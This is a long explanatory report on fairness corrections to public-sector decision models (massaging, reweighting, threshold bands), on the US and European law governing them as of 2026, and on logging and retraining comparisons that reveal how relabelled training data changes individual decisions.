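Kamiran and colleagues' other method uses several models. If they all give an applicant the same result, that result stands. If their results differ, applicants from B get the grant and applicants from A do not. The office doesn't set a band, but someone still chooses the models, and adding one can increase the number of applicants with differing results but never reduce it.

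### How the three families compare

| | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key number | Target gap between groups, or limit on distortion | Weight λ | Width of the band |
| How to find out whether the correction decided a case | Train another model on the original data and compare | Train another model with λ at zero and compare | Compare the original score with the final result |
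| Group membership used at the moment of decision | Usually not | Depends on the version | Yes |

An engineer working alone can set any of these numbers, but a manager can most easily take responsibility for the width of the band. Before approving it, she can count how many of last year's applicants scored between 0.45 and 0.55 and see which would have had a different result.

If the office keeps the original score and shows it to her, an affected person could learn from a single line in its records that the band decided her case. In-processing offers her little more than pre-processing does, because both require someone to train a second model, and some of the differences between the two models may be due to chance. Boswell and Prakash's claim of greater transparency is therefore much stronger for post-processing than for in-processing.

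In-processing methods vary the most in how they use group membership. An adversarially trained model requires group labels only during training. Kamishima's published version fits separate weights for each group, so the office has to know which group a new applicant belongs to. An engineer could avoid this by applying the same kind of penalty to a single set of weights.

Post-processing has also done well in experiments. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt (2024) compared thousands of models on several datasets and found that no other method they could evaluate achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates than post-processing. They attributed some earlier results to unfair comparisons, such as testing one method on a stronger underlying model than another. The post-processing they tested sets different thresholds for different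 groups, so its results depend on using group membership in each decision.

Krco and colleagues found that methods with similar group results can affect different people. An office that switches from one family of methods to another may therefore report the same grant rates but refuse different applicants. Sorelle Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared fairness methods and found that many were sensitive even to how the researchers split a dataset between training and testing.

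### Whether the alternatives leave the law alone

Reweighting can count as changing the data or changing the model, depending on where the engineer records the weight. In the earlier example, an engineer gave refusals in group A a weight of 1.25. The engineer can store that number in a new column of the training file, or write an instruction in the training code to count errors on those cases 1.25 times. Either way, the algorithm performs the same calculation and produces the same model. Under Boswell and Prakash's approach, the column would be an objectionable repair of the data and the instruction an acceptable alternative. They concede that the difference between the families is "subtle" and that engineers often combine them.

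The northern applicant who scores 0.52 could lose her grant under any of the three methods. Massaging the data or raising λ might lower her score to 0.48, and the band would refuse her even at 0.52. Her circumstances and the regulations are the same in each case. If massaging amounts to a legal rule, so do the other two methods, because all three pass the same four tests.

Only the traceability part of the argument remains, but it still matters a good deal. With a band, the office can list everyone whose result it reversed, write to them, and drop the correction without retraining anything. The original and corrected decisions both exist, so a tribunal could compare them.

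Even this advantage can disappear over time, because offices retrain their models, often on their own recent decisions. If an office stores only the final result, the refusal of an applicant who scored 0.52 enters the next training file as an ordinary refusal. The correction then changes the training data, even though nobody edited a record.

### Why the most visible correction is the most exposed

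A record that reads "score 0.52, group A, refused" is close to proof that the applicant would have got the money had she belonged to group B. If the groups are racial, this would probably count as disparate treatment under American law and require an exceptionally strong justification. An office that is open about its correction therefore gives the applicant evidence for a lawsuit, whereas she would have little to show a court if the office had massaged its data instead.

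The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that courts should not treat every such correction as discrimination. She would first ask whether a race-aware method discriminates at all, whereas other scholars had tried to defend these methods as affirmative action, which concedes that they discriminate and must be justified. She points out that the law tolerates some awareness of race, as when an employer tries to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. She thinks heavy scrutiny should apply when a decision-maker prefers individuals from one group, and she does not count removing an unfair obstacle for everyone as such a preference.

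Kim's argument depends on there being no single correct model. Building a model involves many choices, and models that perform equally well can make different predictions about the same person. Someone who does worse under a corrected model therefore hasn't necessarily lost something they were entitled to. Kim considers it lawful to repair deficient data or reconsider what the model should predict. She thinks some other strategies are probably unlawful. She considers the use of race at the moment of prediction legally uncertain, although she sees strong arguments for some versions of it.

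This reasoning works well for an engineer who has to choose some way of filling in missing incomes and picks the one that harms fewer minority applicants. It works less well for the band, because the uncorrected score is in the file as a baseline. Massaging falls in between, because the engineer picks old cases by group but the finished model applies one formula to everybody.

The US Justice Department takes nearly the opposite view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) advised that even a step that is neutral on its face is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group who are "balanced down". It drew on a case in which the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better.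 The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

Under the department's reasoning, hiding race from the model at the moment of decision would not protect an office, because massaging by race or training with a racial penalty is still meant to change the balance between groups. Kim judges a correction by how it treats individuals, while the department judges it by why someone adopted it. An engineer's notes explaining the purpose of a data change would help an office under Kim's approach but could defeat its case under the department's.

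A case now before the Supreme Court may affect which approach prevails. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the Court agreed on October 19 to hear a challenge to a Maryland school district. Pupils there qualify for a lottery for selective schools through their test results, but those at more affluent schools need higher marks. Parents say the district designed this neutral-looking policy to admit fewer Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the case because those children still made up a larger share of the pupils winning places than of applicants.

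The justices will consider whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must also show disproportionate harm. If they decide it does not have to, people who lose out from corrections that ignore race at the moment of decision would find it easier to sue, though they would still have to discover the correction.

### US federal policy in late 2026

Federal agencies reversed their position within about two years. In April 2024, the Department of Justice and other agencies warned in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that datasets containing historical bias could lead to unlawful discrimination. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

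Several agencies have since acted on that order:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs. It reads that law as covering only intentional discrimination.
- In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidelines on hiring were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects alone.
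- In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims "in any context".
- By the autumn, the agency responsible for the hiring guidelines had sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The change at the Justice Department matters most for public bodies, because many of them run on federal money. The FTC argues against this kind of liability in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. It says that almost every policy affects groups differently, so a business can reliably protect itself only by balancing its results by race. It also lists the four-fifths rule, the convention that DWP uses in Britain, among "suspect" statistical methods.

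None of this has repealed the underlying statutes. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment discrimination law, and that neither an agency nor the president can remove it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts. Disparate-impact liability also survives in housing law, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). Employers can therefore still face private lawsuits for ignoring a disparity, even though correcting it may lead to a federal investigation.

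In December 2025 Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their AI models. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued in July, warns that a company may be deceiving customers if it steers its system away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with state law.

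The proposal's main target is Colorado. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the state replaced its original AI law in May, before it took effect. The old law required companies to avoid algorithmic discrimination and assess their systems' impact. The new one, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops both duties and relies on the state's existing discrimination law, though it still covers decisions about essential government services. The FTC said the new version raised many of the same concerns and that federal law might override it.

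The Federal Register describes the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal about companies that market AI systems. It would not govern a public office that builds its own model, but it might apply to a firm that sells scores to such an office. The firm could avoid the charge of deception by truthfully stating that its model is designed for aims other than those customers would expect. Like Boswell and Prakash, the FTC objects to unannounced corrections. But a firm that announces a racial correction also supplies evidence of its purpose, and that evidence would count against it under the Justice Department's reasoning.

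### Does correction falsify or repair?

In its proposal, the FTC assumes that a model has a truthful output, which correction distorts. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes the concern that customers assume a system is designed for truth and accuracy when its maker has quietly steered it towards equity or the correction of historical injustice. This complaint is reasonable where the model predicts something that can be checked. If a lender pays for an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the seller has shifted that estimate to equalise two groups, the lender hasn't received what it bought.

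Opponents of the proposal reject the assumption. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that a language model is accurate when it matches the patterns in its training text, which "does not inherently reflect the ground truth state of the world". The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that addressing bias necessarily makes a system less accurate. CyberScoop, a technology news site, reported criticism from across the political spectrum and noted that the FTC had not fully explained how it would identify ideological bias.

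The disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular model than for AI in general, because much depends on what the labels record. In the imaginary benefits office, a model that reproduces wrongful refusals of southerners accurately predicts the officers' decisions but misclassifies eligible applicants, so correcting it brings the results closer to the truth.

In a harder example from Kim, a model may predict more loan defaults among Black borrowers because discrimination in the labour market has left them with lower incomes. If the prediction is right, lowering it would make it less accurate. Someone could still object to making borrowers bear the effects of other people's discrimination, but that objection is about how lenders use the prediction. A lender could address it by changing its loan terms without changing the score.

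A band around the threshold cannot distinguish these two situations any better than massaging can, because both methods use only scores and groups.

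## What keeps data changes hidden and what the law requires to be disclosed

The northern applicant who lost her grant after the benefits office relabelled 400 old cases can object only if she finds out about the change, and four things can stop her. The office or its supplier may treat the data as secret. The file contains other people's private records. The engineer may not have recorded the change. Even if a record exists, nobody may be able to connect the change to her refusal. Laws and court rulings, mostly European, address each barrier, but most were made to deal with problems other than altered training data.

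### Secrecy claims

Suppliers and agencies often refuse to say how a system works, as Idaho's Medicaid program did when it called its budget formula a trade secret. The leading English case on this is *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), decided by the Court of Appeal. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. Edward Bridges argued, among other things, that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes.

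His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that a system trained on an unbalanced set of faces can produce more false alarms for some groups. Checking for this requires knowing at least how many men, women and people of different races the training data contained, which the police did not know. Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier, gave evidence that the exact makeup, size and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He said the data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but Jain thought this was too little information to rule out bias.

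The court did not decide which of them was right, and nobody had shown that this software was biased. The police lost on this point because they had never tried to find out whether it was, either directly or through independent verification. The judges wrote that the supplier's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", but that the police could not delegate their duty to it. They also rejected the argument that officers checked every match before acting on it, because people misidentify faces too and those checks gave the police no information about bias in the software.

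The police's own figures showed that the system had raised 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Among alerts about women, 82 percent were false, compared with 66 percent of those about men. The officer who compiled the figures saw no bias, but the court pointed out that they covered only people who had triggered an alert. To protect privacy, the system deleted almost everyone else's data immediately, so nobody could calculate how often it wrongly flagged members of each group.

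*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying question as how to divide the burden of testing and proof between the government and the person affected. *Bridges* puts the burden of testing on the government, which seems right, since Bridges could not test the software himself. But the duty requires only reasonable steps, and the parties agreed that a declaration was a sufficient remedy, so the supplier never had to release its data.

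An office could also satisfy the duty by having someone test a model's results without looking at how the supplier prepared the data. If an engineer has massaged the data, the model would probably pass, because the purpose of massaging was to produce equal rates.

Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025 by ordering the government to hand over a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. The program, BOSCO, checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns one of three results: she meets the requirements, she does not, or the program could not check.

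The Free Software Foundation Europe campaigns for software whose code anyone may study. According to FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, the discount had about 1.5 million beneficiaries after BOSCO's checks, down from 2.4 million under the previous scheme, though an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. Stricter rules and the need to reapply may explain much of the drop, but some rejected applicants believed the software had made mistakes. One was a widowed pensioner who should have qualified regardless of her income.

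Civio (2025), a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, first asked for BOSCO's code in 2018. Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but let it keep the code, and two lower courts agreed. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) overturned those decisions. The judges gave less weight to intellectual property because the state had created BOSCO for a public task and was not competing in a market.

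The government also argued that disclosure would help hackers. The judges replied that this risk exists for every program, so accepting it as a general objection would make the right of access meaningless. They noted that the ministry could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring a confidentiality agreement or a promise of limited use.

It is unclear what Civio has received since. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* makes the case documents public, including the functional analysis that the ministry supplied earlier in the dispute, and its *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* adds an English translation of the judgment. The source code is not among the case documents, but the ministry could have given it to Civio privately, since the judges allowed for confidentiality.

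BOSCO applies rules that people wrote by hand, so the rules are visible in its code. A programmer could find the line that checks income and see whether the software looks for a widow's pension before rejecting someone. The training code for the benefits office's model would be much less informative, because the same code would produce different models from the original and flipped labels. A reader might find the change if the engineer had flipped the labels with a script and the office released that script too. If she had edited the data file by hand, or a contractor had delivered it already altered, the code would contain no trace of the change.

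Spain's Supreme Court quoted a 2022 equality law under which public bodies must, where technically feasible, favour mechanisms for reducing bias in their algorithms. These mechanisms must cover the algorithms' design and training data. But the passage the court quoted gives individuals no right to see that data.

### Privacy

The Spanish judges could disregard privacy concerns because BOSCO's code contained no personal data. A file of past benefit cases is almost entirely personal data, so an office has a much better reason to withhold it.

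From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports, which later examined Amsterdam's Smart Check, spent nearly two years obtaining material about the model. The city released the training code, the list of the model's 315 variables, its evaluations of the model and eventually the model itself, but not the training data.

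The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent the journalists charts of how each variable's values were distributed. The file containing the charts also included real rows of data, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was an accident and asked the journalists to delete the rows. They decided to keep them in a secure location until they had published their findings, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law.

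The rows showed that the file seriously underrepresented young people. Only 52 people in it, about 0.4 percent, were under 27. Young people made up almost 7 percent of the city's recipients, so a representative file would have had about 880. Age was also the model's most important variable, and being young raised a person's score, so the model had learned from very few examples to treat young people as risky.

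The file was also unrepresentative in its share of people labeled for fraud, a label that included unintentional breaches. Internal documents showed that about half of the people in the file had this label, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. The city had mixed randomly chosen people with people it had investigated after anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups.

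A chart of ages next to the city's population figures would have shown readers that young people were missing, even without the rows. An office can disclose many data changes this way without exposing anyone. If it drops a region, for instance, it can publish the number of cases from each region before and after the change.

Massaging is harder to see in a chart of outcomes, because the total number of grants stays the same. But a table of outcomes by group would show exactly equal grant rates, which might make a careful reader suspicious.

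Publishing the whole altered file would expose people's private information without revealing what the engineer had changed. Rotterdam never gave the journalists the labels, which marked each person as "fraud" or "no fraud", so they could not compare the model's error rates for different groups. Even with the labels, they would have needed the original file or a list of changes to find any that had been flipped, because a flipped label looks like any other.

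Privacy law can also limit an office's own checks. The office needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a data change harms an ethnic minority, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives that information special protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force extend the legal basis for some uses of personal data to detect bias. This should help developers find biased data, but it gives outsiders no new access to the repairs that developers then make.

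### No record of the change

A right to see documents is of little use if the engineer kept no record. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main law that would require one. Its strictest duties cover systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems, listed in Annex III, that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and various systems used in policing, migration and the courts. Most duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name, so an office that builds its own model is a provider.

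Article 10 requires providers to follow suitable practices for managing training data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measures, examine it for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those biases. Massaging would fall under the article both as a labelling operation and as a measure against bias. The article also requires data to be as free of errors as possible. It doesn't specify whether a flipped label is an error or the correction of one, so a regulator might regard it as either.

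Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including where the training data came from, how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it, and the main design choices and the reasons for them.

If the benefits office documented the change honestly, it would therefore state that an engineer had relabelled 400 cases to equalise grant rates between areas. It would not have to identify the cases, because Annex IV requires descriptions of methods and data sets. A less open provider might write only that it had corrected labels to reduce bias, and a regulator would then have to decide whether that was enough.

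The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to national authorities that ask. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can also obtain the training data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can ask for the documentation when they need it for their work. The Act gives no such right to applicants, their lawyers or journalists.

An office that buys its model receives instructions for use, which must include information about the training data only where appropriate. For benefits systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. Unless a regulator has reason to ask for the file, nobody outside the provider might ever read it.

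These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for standalone systems on the Annex III list and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

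The authorities' enforcement powers started on the original date, so for sixteen months they can enforce other parts of the Act but cannot penalise a provider for lacking this documentation. Public bodies may have even longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance, unless someone significantly changed the design first.

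Some older laws may fill part of the gap. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, point out that the Dutch Archive Act requires public bodies to keep information about the algorithms they use organised and accessible. This would help preserve an engineer's notes, but it would help less if she never made any.

They also describe a more unusual Dutch rule for partnerships in which agencies pool data, for example to fight organised crime. A partnership that finds an inaccuracy in a source file must correct it and report it to the organisation that supplied the data. If a similar rule covered the benefits office, an engineer who thought an old refusal was wrong would have to tell the people responsible for the original records, who could then check the paper file. Even this rule would probably not apply to massaging, because nobody has found the original decision to be inaccurate.

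### Explaining one person's result

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

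The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be acceptable to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

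This helps someone who wants to know why she scored badly, but it would probably not reveal a flipped label. The office could tell the northern applicant that she would have got the grant if her rent had been £30 higher. That answer would be correct and useful, but the office could give her the same kind of answer if nobody had changed the training data.

Her lawyer could argue that the "principles actually applied" to her included the decision to equalise grant rates between north and south, since that decision lowered her score. The argument is reasonable, but the ruling concerned the use of the customer's own data, and the flipped labels were attached to other people's data. A court would have to extend the ruling to accept the argument.

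The right also applies only to automated decisions. In 2023 the same court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An office whose staff nearly always follow the score might therefore be covered. DWP's arrangement would be a weaker case because the employee doesn't see the score, and the EU court's recent rulings do not bind British courts.

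Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which people take part. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the office for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention training data, so the office could probably comply by explaining that the model gave the applicant a score of 0.58, mainly because of income and rent, and that an officer accepted it.

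It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026, and that the Omnibus postponed only certain obligations and categories of system. Article 86 is separate from the duties to manage and document data, so it may already apply. An office could argue that the right covers only high-risk systems and therefore doesn't apply until the postponed rules for those systems do.

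### The AERIUS rulings

The duty that comes closest to covering data changes arose from a dispute about nitrogen pollution. Dutch authorities used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on protected nature areas, and relied on the results when granting permits. Opponents of a permit could see the calculated figure but struggled to check how the software had produced it.

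In May 2017 the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, ruled that the ministers and other authorities responsible had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind their decisions. Verboeket and van den Brink summarise this as a duty to publish the information fully, promptly, on the authority's own initiative and in a form accessible to third parties. The duty rests on older principles of Dutch law that require authorities to prepare decisions carefully and give reasons for them. It also rests on the principle that both sides in a case should have a fair chance to argue it, which is difficult if one side faces a "black box".

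Most other disclosure duties apply only when someone asks, and the northern applicant has no reason to ask. After AERIUS, the authority has to disclose without being asked. The duty also covers choices and assumptions, whereas the BOSCO order covered code. Relabeling 400 cases is a choice, and it rests on the assumption that the gap between the areas should not exist. The office could publish both in two sentences without exposing any past applicant.

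A second AERIUS ruling, in July 2018, narrowed the duty by distinguishing data that a user enters for a particular decision from standard data that the software uses in every case. Authorities must explain their choices about the case-specific data without being asked. They need to release the standard data only if a party to the case says she needs it for her appeal, and she should specify which data where possible.

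A training file looks more like standard data, since the same file lies behind every score. If a court treated the relabeling as standard data too, the applicant would have to request the flipped labels, and she could hardly specify them. It seems better to treat the file as standard data but the decision to relabel it as a choice that the office must announce. Neither ruling settles this, because AERIUS is a calculation tool that does not learn from past decisions.

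Later Dutch cases have strengthened the duty somewhat. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that electronically stored data relevant to a case is part of the case documents, which the authority must give to the other party and the court unless there are compelling reasons for secrecy. Verboeket and van den Brink add that an authority remains responsible for following these rules when it hires a private firm. This is similar to the position in *Bridges*, but the Dutch rules also provide for the affected person to see the material.

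This case law applied to Amsterdam when it ran Smart Check, but the city's register entry did not mention the reweighting. That omission was not necessarily illegal. The principles behind the AERIUS duty apply primarily to formal decisions, such as a permit or the refusal of a benefit, and picking someone for investigation probably isn't one. Under Dutch law, the principles can also apply to other official actions, but what they require there is less clear. The duty would fit the decision to refuse the northern applicant better than the choice of whom to investigate.

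### Access in other countries

The chapter on the Netherlands is part of a 2026 comparative study of automated decisions by public bodies. A later chapter, della Cananea (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, compares how different legal systems would treat an imaginary teacher called Caio. An algorithm assigns him to a distant school even though lower-ranked colleagues get the schools they wanted, and he asks for the source code.

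| Country | What Caio could probably obtain |
|---|---|
| Estonia | The code, which is already online for everyone |
| Italy | The code, by a court order that is fairly easy to get |
| France | The parameters and, where possible, their relative weights |
| United States | Uncertain, because of intellectual property and restrictive federal courts |
| China | Uncertain, because intellectual property can stand in the way |

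della Cananea concludes that the code is generally accessible, and the Italian rulings on teacher transfers support this for Italy. Practice can be less generous than the law appears. FSFE notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access to code despite a 2016 law that counts it among government documents. In the Netherlands, a court allowed parliament to keep secret the code of an app for watching its debates, and the Spanish judgment does not bind courts in other countries.

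Even the rules that require the most disclosure deal mainly with code and parameters. The French rule could help in the benefits office, because the weights would show how much the postcode counts in the current model, but not that it counted for more before the engineer changed the labels.

### Who would learn about a flipped label

If every one of these duties applied to the benefits office, the results for the 400 relabelled cases would probably be as follows.

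| Duty | Would it reveal the relabelling? | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality duty after *Bridges* | Only if the office asked how the data was prepared | The office |
| Access to code after BOSCO | Only if the code included the script that flipped the labels | Whoever requested the code |
| AI Act documentation | Yes, as a method but not case by case | Regulators that asked for it |
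| GDPR explanation after C-203/22 | Probably not | The applicant |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Probably not | The applicant |
| AERIUS duty | Yes, if a court treated the relabelling as a choice | Anyone |

The people whose old cases the engineer relabelled may have a stronger claim than the new applicant. Under the GDPR, people can usually get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and have inaccuracies corrected. A woman who received a grant in 2019 could therefore object if the training file now records a refusal. The office might answer that the label is now only a number for training a model and no longer a statement about her.

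She is unlikely to start that argument, because she received her money years ago and loses nothing from the change. If the engineer removed the names before training, the office also might not be able to find her row.

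## Ways to show what was changed and what difference it made

Suppose the benefits office wants to disclose the 400 labels that its engineer flipped. It can describe the change in a written log with little effort, but it has to train more models to learn whose results changed. Outsiders then need some reason to believe the office's account, which is harder to provide when they can't see the file for privacy reasons.

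### A log of data changes

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known template for describing a dataset, the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet is a list of questions for the dataset's creators. Several concern changes to the data, such as whether the creators removed any cases, how they dealt with missing values, and whether they saved the raw data as well as the cleaned version.

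A datasheet describes a file as a whole, so it would not have to identify the relabelled cases, and neither would the AI Act's documentation. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets for tracking versions or proving what a dataset contains.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, in which courts mostly review how an official reached a decision and seldom whether it was the right one. A reviewer could examine a model the same way if the organisation kept suitable records at every stage, from commissioning to investigation. For pre-processing, those records would cover choices such as how the engineer filled in missing values and which proxies she used. Cobbe and colleagues also want managers to document their approval of developers' decisions, and consider it useful to record the options that developers rejected.

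Drawing on both proposals, the office's log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | Changed 200 southern refusals to grants and 200 northern grants to refusals |
| Reason | To give both areas the same grant rate |
| Selection | Cases closest to the border in a preliminary model |
| Records affected | 400 case numbers with old and new labels, in a restricted file |
| Alternatives rejected | Reweighting; leaving the file unchanged |
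| Author | Engineer's name and the date |
| Approval | Manager's name, the date, and the test results she saw |
| Versions | The file before and after, and the script that changed it |

The office could publish everything except the case numbers and the files. Writing the entry takes a few minutes, and storing a second copy of 10,000 rows costs almost nothing.

Getting people to make log entries at all is harder. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", in which staff fail to record something because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it. Idaho's software rejected 265 records though nobody had decided to drop them, so even a conscientious employee might have had nothing to log. An automatic count of the records entering and leaving each step would have shown 998 going in and 733 coming out.

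Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can require vast storage, endanger privacy and overwhelm reviewers with detail. An entry about 400 flipped labels would be easy to miss among thousands about date formats. It seems sensible to give each change to labels or weights, and each large deletion, its own entry and to group the rest.

A log can also be false, because it is an ordinary computer file that someone can rewrite to describe events that never happened (Kroll et al., 2017, *Accountable Algorithms*). Organisations therefore usually restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to a separate system. In the benefits office, the engineer who changes the data should not be able to edit the log afterwards.

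### Records that the software keeps

The US Constitution requires the government to account for public money, and *The Structural Law of Data* (Fahey and Castro Fernandez, 2026) argues that the government should account for its data in a similar way. The paper criticises existing federal data inventories, which do not show how data moves between agencies or what data they used to train AI.

Their "data accounting" would rely on provenance, a history that software keeps of where data came from, who has altered it and what they used it for. They imagine someone hovering over a spreadsheet cell to see its history, or searching across the whole government for data used to train AI. In the benefits office, the history of a flipped label would show that the label read "refused" until a particular afternoon in March.

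This technique could catch changes that nobody thought to log. It is increasingly reliable within one database, but Fahey and Castro Fernandez say that following data across systems, teams and institutions remains a significant technical challenge. That is a serious limit for public offices because so many of them use contractors. If an office exports its file and the contractor sends back an altered copy, the history may show only that 10,000 new rows arrived.

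Provenance records also cannot explain why an engineer made a change. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets, partly because answering a datasheet's questions by hand makes people think about what they are doing. An office would do best to record changes automatically and have the engineer write a short explanation of the reasons for them.

### The retraining comparison

Neither kind of record shows who gained or lost. For that, the office can make a retraining comparison:

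1. Retrieve the training file as it was before the change and as it was afterwards.
2. Train one model on each file, with the same features, code, settings and threshold.
3. Run the same 10,000 recent applications through both models.
4. List every application on which the two decisions differ, and in which direction.
5. Train another model on the original file with a new random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, and count how many decisions differ from those of the first original model.

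Suppose the office gets these results:

| Models compared | Refusal became grant | Grant became refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file and changed file | 230 | 170 | 400 |
| Original file with two different seeds | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The full list shows 400 applicants whose decisions changed, but a manager who looked only at spending would see 60 more grants and might think that the relabelling had affected only 60 people. The figure of 400 is too high as a measure of the engineer's influence, because retraining on identical data already changes 120 decisions. Some of the 400 might therefore have had a different result even if she had left every label alone. Without the baseline in the second row, the office could not tell whether a data change had a real effect.

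Subtracting the baseline leaves 280, a fair first estimate of the effect. But one pair of seeds is not enough to rely on, because another pair might change 90 decisions or 150. The office should train perhaps twenty models on each file and average the differences.

Even with many runs, the subtraction undercounts people whose chances changed only somewhat. Write p for the share of models trained on the original file that grant a person's claim, and q for the share of models trained on the changed file that do. Two original models disagree about her with probability 2p(1 − p), and two changed models with probability 2q(1 − q). One model of each kind disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves

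(p − q)²

Someone whose chance of a grant falls from 100 percent to zero therefore counts as one whole person. Someone whose chance falls from 65 to 40 percent counts as 0.25², or a sixteenth of a person, although losing 25 points matters to her. The office should report each person's share as well as the total.

Those shares also show why it is hard to attribute a single refusal to the data change. Here are three applicants whom the office has refused, with twenty models trained on each file:

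| Applicant | Grants from original file | Grants from changed file | What the office can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | The relabelling almost certainly cost her the grant |
| Second | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | The relabelling lowered her chances |
| Third | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | The relabelling probably made no difference |

The second applicant cannot learn whether she would have been paid without the change. The office decides real claims with one model, and a model trained on the original file might have refused her too. Using the same seed for both files doesn't settle the question, because another seed would have been equally legitimate and might have given the opposite answer. Some models don't have this problem because their training involves no random choices. If the five-neighbour vote described earlier breaks ties by a fixed rule, its baseline is zero and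 every changed decision comes from the change to the data.

A department that wanted its relabelling to seem harmless could also cheat by trying many seeds and reporting the pair with the largest baseline. Kroll and colleagues note that a computer can redo its random choices thousands of times until the output suits the operator, and that any single result will look valid. The department could avoid suspicion by having an outsider draw the seeds in advance and then publishing every run.

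Forty training runs are affordable for a simple model and 10,000 cases, but a large language model would cost far more to retrain. Missing material is probably a more common obstacle than cost, because the comparison is impossible if the engineer saved over the original file. Amsterdam still had its data but could not reproduce its split between training and test data.

### Letting outsiders run tests

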